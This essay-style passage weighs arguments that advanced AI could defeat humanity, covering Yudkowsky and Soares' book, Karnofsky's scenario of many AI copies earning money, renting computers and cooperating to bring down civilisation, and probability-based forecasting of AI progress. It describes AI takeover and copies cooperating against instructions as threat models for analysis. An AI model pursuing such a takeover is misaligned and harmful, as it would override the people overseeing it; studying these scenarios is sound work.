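In 2008, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. That may be true, but considering the right theory is much easier than knowing that it is right.

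Protein design is better evidence that AI can end a long delay. In 1981 Eric Drexler proposed designing proteins as a first step towards building devices atom by atom. He writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that progress was disappointing for forty years, until AI made the design problem tractable. The devices themselves still need to be built.

### A danger with no description

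If the only argument for fearing AI were that it will use a method people cannot imagine, a critic could fairly object that the same argument would justify fearing anything. Nobody fears that a hermit has an unimaginable weapon, because there is no reason to think he knows more than everyone else. The argument about AI has the further premise that a superintelligence would understand far more than people do. The example of the Aztecs is not evidence for that premise, which has to be supported by what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

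Davies (2025), in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, complains that the book offers no such evidence. Davies argues that AI only finds correlations in data and that nothing shows this can lead to innovation. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have answered that part of the complaint. One commenter replied that the book is only about what would happen *if* somebody built a superintelligence. Another commenter responded that the book's proposed worldwide ban makes sense only if somebody is likely to build one soon.

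Both commenters have a point. The claim about who would win can be conditional, but a policy also depends on how likely and how close the danger is. The computer scientist Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, thinks that many people began to treat a hypothetical danger as a forecast after ChatGPT appeared. Some of them can now cite measured progress to support the change, though the forecasts still vary by decades.

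People who predict that a more capable AI would defeat humans, without saying how it would win, usually defend the prediction by comparison with chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game in less than a day in 2017 and then beat Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time. Anyone can predict that AlphaZero would beat a human beginner, even though nobody can predict its moves. Mowshowitz uses the same comparison in *Book Review*.

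The chess comparison is good, but we can predict that a chess program will win because such programs have a long record of winning from equal positions. There is no similar record of AI fighting humanity. The starting position matters too, since no program can win with a lone king against a competent player who has a king and queen. A prediction about whether a superintelligence would win therefore depends partly on its starting resources and its opponents.

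If Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a method, they face the opposite complaint, that it sounds like science fiction. Mowshowitz warns that a reader may dismiss every other danger because one detail in such a scenario seems silly. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* groups AI that writes award-winning literature with AI that enslaves humanity as "wild sci-fi stories", although the two would need very different evidence.

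The older *Superintelligence FAQ* answers the complaint by noting that Google paid $400 million for DeepMind, which had insisted on an AI ethics board. This shows that people with money and expertise took the idea seriously, but they could have been wrong. As with the death ray, a resemblance to fiction is a weak reason for doubt when there is other evidence.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

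In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky avoids most of these difficulties by leaving out superintelligence and unknown technology. He imagines an AI that can do roughly anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, but no better than a person would. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers that trained it could run a great many copies. On the estimates he uses, which assume the AI arrives around 2036, they could run several hundred million for a year.

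That would be equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and increase their numbers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet.

The number of copies is uncertain. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing power to do its best work, there would be several million copies rather than several hundred million. That is still more than ten times Google's staff, but no longer comparable in size to the human workforce.

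Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, so that he can ask only whether they could succeed. One objection is that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He replies that the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against that of people. But this is true only if the AIs take the same side. The peoples of central Mexico greatly outnumbered the Spaniards, but many of them fought for Cortés.

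The conquest otherwise fits Karnofsky's version better than it fits the story about a gun. Cortés won with allies, supplies and reinforcements, all of which the Mexica understood. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people would lose to a superintelligence even if it had no spectacular new technology to discover, so their conclusion doesn't require an unimaginable weapon either. Without one, they would have to rely more on evidence about how many AIs there would be, what their motives would be and whether they would cooperate.

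### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three different conclusions from past surprises, and the evidence does not support them equally.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "I cannot picture it" is weak evidence against a capability | People have often failed to picture things that turned out to work |
| Capabilities that nobody has listed deserve some probability | Earlier lists have missed important things, and the present list is probably incomplete too |
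| A particular catastrophe is likely | Somebody builds a very capable AI, its aims conflict with ours, its copies cooperate, nobody stops it in time, and it finds a method that works |

The claim about imagination doesn't depend on any assumption about AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that people could not picture how to do 60% of the feats that engineers later managed and 80% of those they never managed. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so if a feat starts with a 20% probability, failing to picture it lowers that to about 16%. A calculation showing that the feat would break a law of physics would lower it much more, so it is a mistake to treat the two as equally strong evidence.

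Forecasters also have strong reason to leave room for capabilities they haven't listed. Car mechanics underestimated the probability of faults missing from a diagram, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers had no question about finding security flaws in software. But an unlisted capability might be harmless, or it might help people defend themselves.

A prediction of catastrophe needs much more, because all five requirements in the table must hold. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each it is 77%, and at 50% each it is 3%. These percentages are illustrative, and a writer can make catastrophe look less likely by splitting the same story into more steps or by leaving out other routes to the same disaster.

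Past surprises are evidence mainly about the last requirement, that the AI finds a method. Suppose someone gives each of the first four requirements an 80% chance and this one 50%, for a total of about 20%. If past surprises lead them to raise the last figure to 95%, the total rises to about 39%. Past surprises can at most double the total, because the last figure can't exceed 100%. Raising the total further would require evidence about the other four requirements.

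Mowshowitz, who would add "probably" to the book's title, names three difficult steps in its extinction scenario. The AI's many copies have to work together, it has to get well ahead of other AIs, and people have to fail to coordinate a response. None of these steps depends on an unimaginable technology, so the story of a soldier who has never seen a gun provides little evidence that any of them would happen.

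### Forecasting without a picture

A forecaster can take unfamiliar capabilities seriously without believing every story about them by starting from a measured trend where one exists, such as METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

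Forecasters should choose a measure before they know the result because, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten warns, somebody can always find *some* measure afterwards on which an advance falls along a straight line.

The next step is to ask what physics allows. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation is

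*speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass at the end)*

To escape the Earth, a rocket must gain at least 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket needs about 13 kilograms at launch for each kilogram that escapes. With gunpowder, it needs about 270, even if we assume a generous exhaust speed of 2 kilometres a second. Air resistance and gravity during the climb increase both figures, but we can still use the calculation to tell which fuel is worth pursuing before we know what the finished rocket will look like.

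Nature can also show that something is possible. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that at 100 atoms per bit, all the world's books would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. He knew this density was possible because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. But we can't predict from physics or nature when engineers will succeed. A modern two-terabyte memory card stores information about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's cube, based on figures from Yudkowsky and Soares.

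Epoch AI thinks people have studied the difficulty of building particular technologies much less than how capable AI may become. It recommends choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. As an example, it cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. It admits that its successful examples, such as Tsiolkovsky's rockets, are selected and that the failures might look much worse.

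Forecasters should assign a stated probability to outcomes they haven't listed, and write down in advance what observation would change their forecast. If AI greatly speeds up research, there may be little time to do this later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions would then have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

### A worked example

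Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, an AI will be able to complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. METR's result from May 2026 was a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate. This example uses that figure, but a real forecast should use the latest result.

Going from 3.1 hours to 160 takes about 5.7 doublings. If the length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, AI reaches 160 hours between April and July 2028. With a doubling every 5.5 months, it gets there around the end of 2028, and with a doubling every seven months, in the autumn of 2029.

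Physics doesn't rule it out, since programmers already do such work with brains that run on about 20 watts. The uncertainty is about the date, and the forecaster might divide that uncertainty as follows, using illustrative percentages.

| Possibility | Probability | Chance of success by the end of 2028 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length keeps doubling every 4 to 4.5 months | 45% | 85% | 38.3% |
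| Doubling slows to every 5.5 to 7 months | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
| A known obstacle, such as a deliberate halt | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Something not on the list | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 55.3% |

The 50% in the fourth row is a guess, because nobody can say how an unlisted development would affect the result. The guess has little effect on the total, which would be about 50% if the figure were 0% and about 60% if it were 100%.

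The same kind of guess can decide the answer in the argument about losing to a superintelligence. If the methods people can name add up to a 3% chance of defeat and the catch-all has a probability of 40%, the total chance of defeat could be anything from 3% to 43%, depending on how likely defeat is if the catch-all happens.

The forecaster also chooses a test for the end of May 2027. By then, the fast trend predicts tasks of about 20 to 25 hours and the slower one about 10 to 14, so a result of at least 18 hours would favour the fast trend. Suppose the chance of this is 75% if the fast trend continues, 15% if it slows, 5% if there is a known obstacle and 40% if something unlisted happens. By Bayes' rule, the forecast then rises from 55% to about 75% if AI reaches 18 hours, and falls to about 40% if it doesn't.

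Whoever writes the question also has to specify who will judge the tasks and what happens if no suitable test exists by 2028. Otherwise the forecast could fail on a technicality, as some forecasts about the Millennium problems will.

Such a test is harder to choose for the claim that AI will defeat people by a method nobody can imagine, because we would expect to find no such method whether or not the claim is true. But researchers can test other parts of the argument, such as how much AI shortens projects that depend on laboratory work and whether separate copies of an AI cooperate against instructions. People who expect a catastrophe and people who dismiss the danger could each say now which results would move them toward the other's view.
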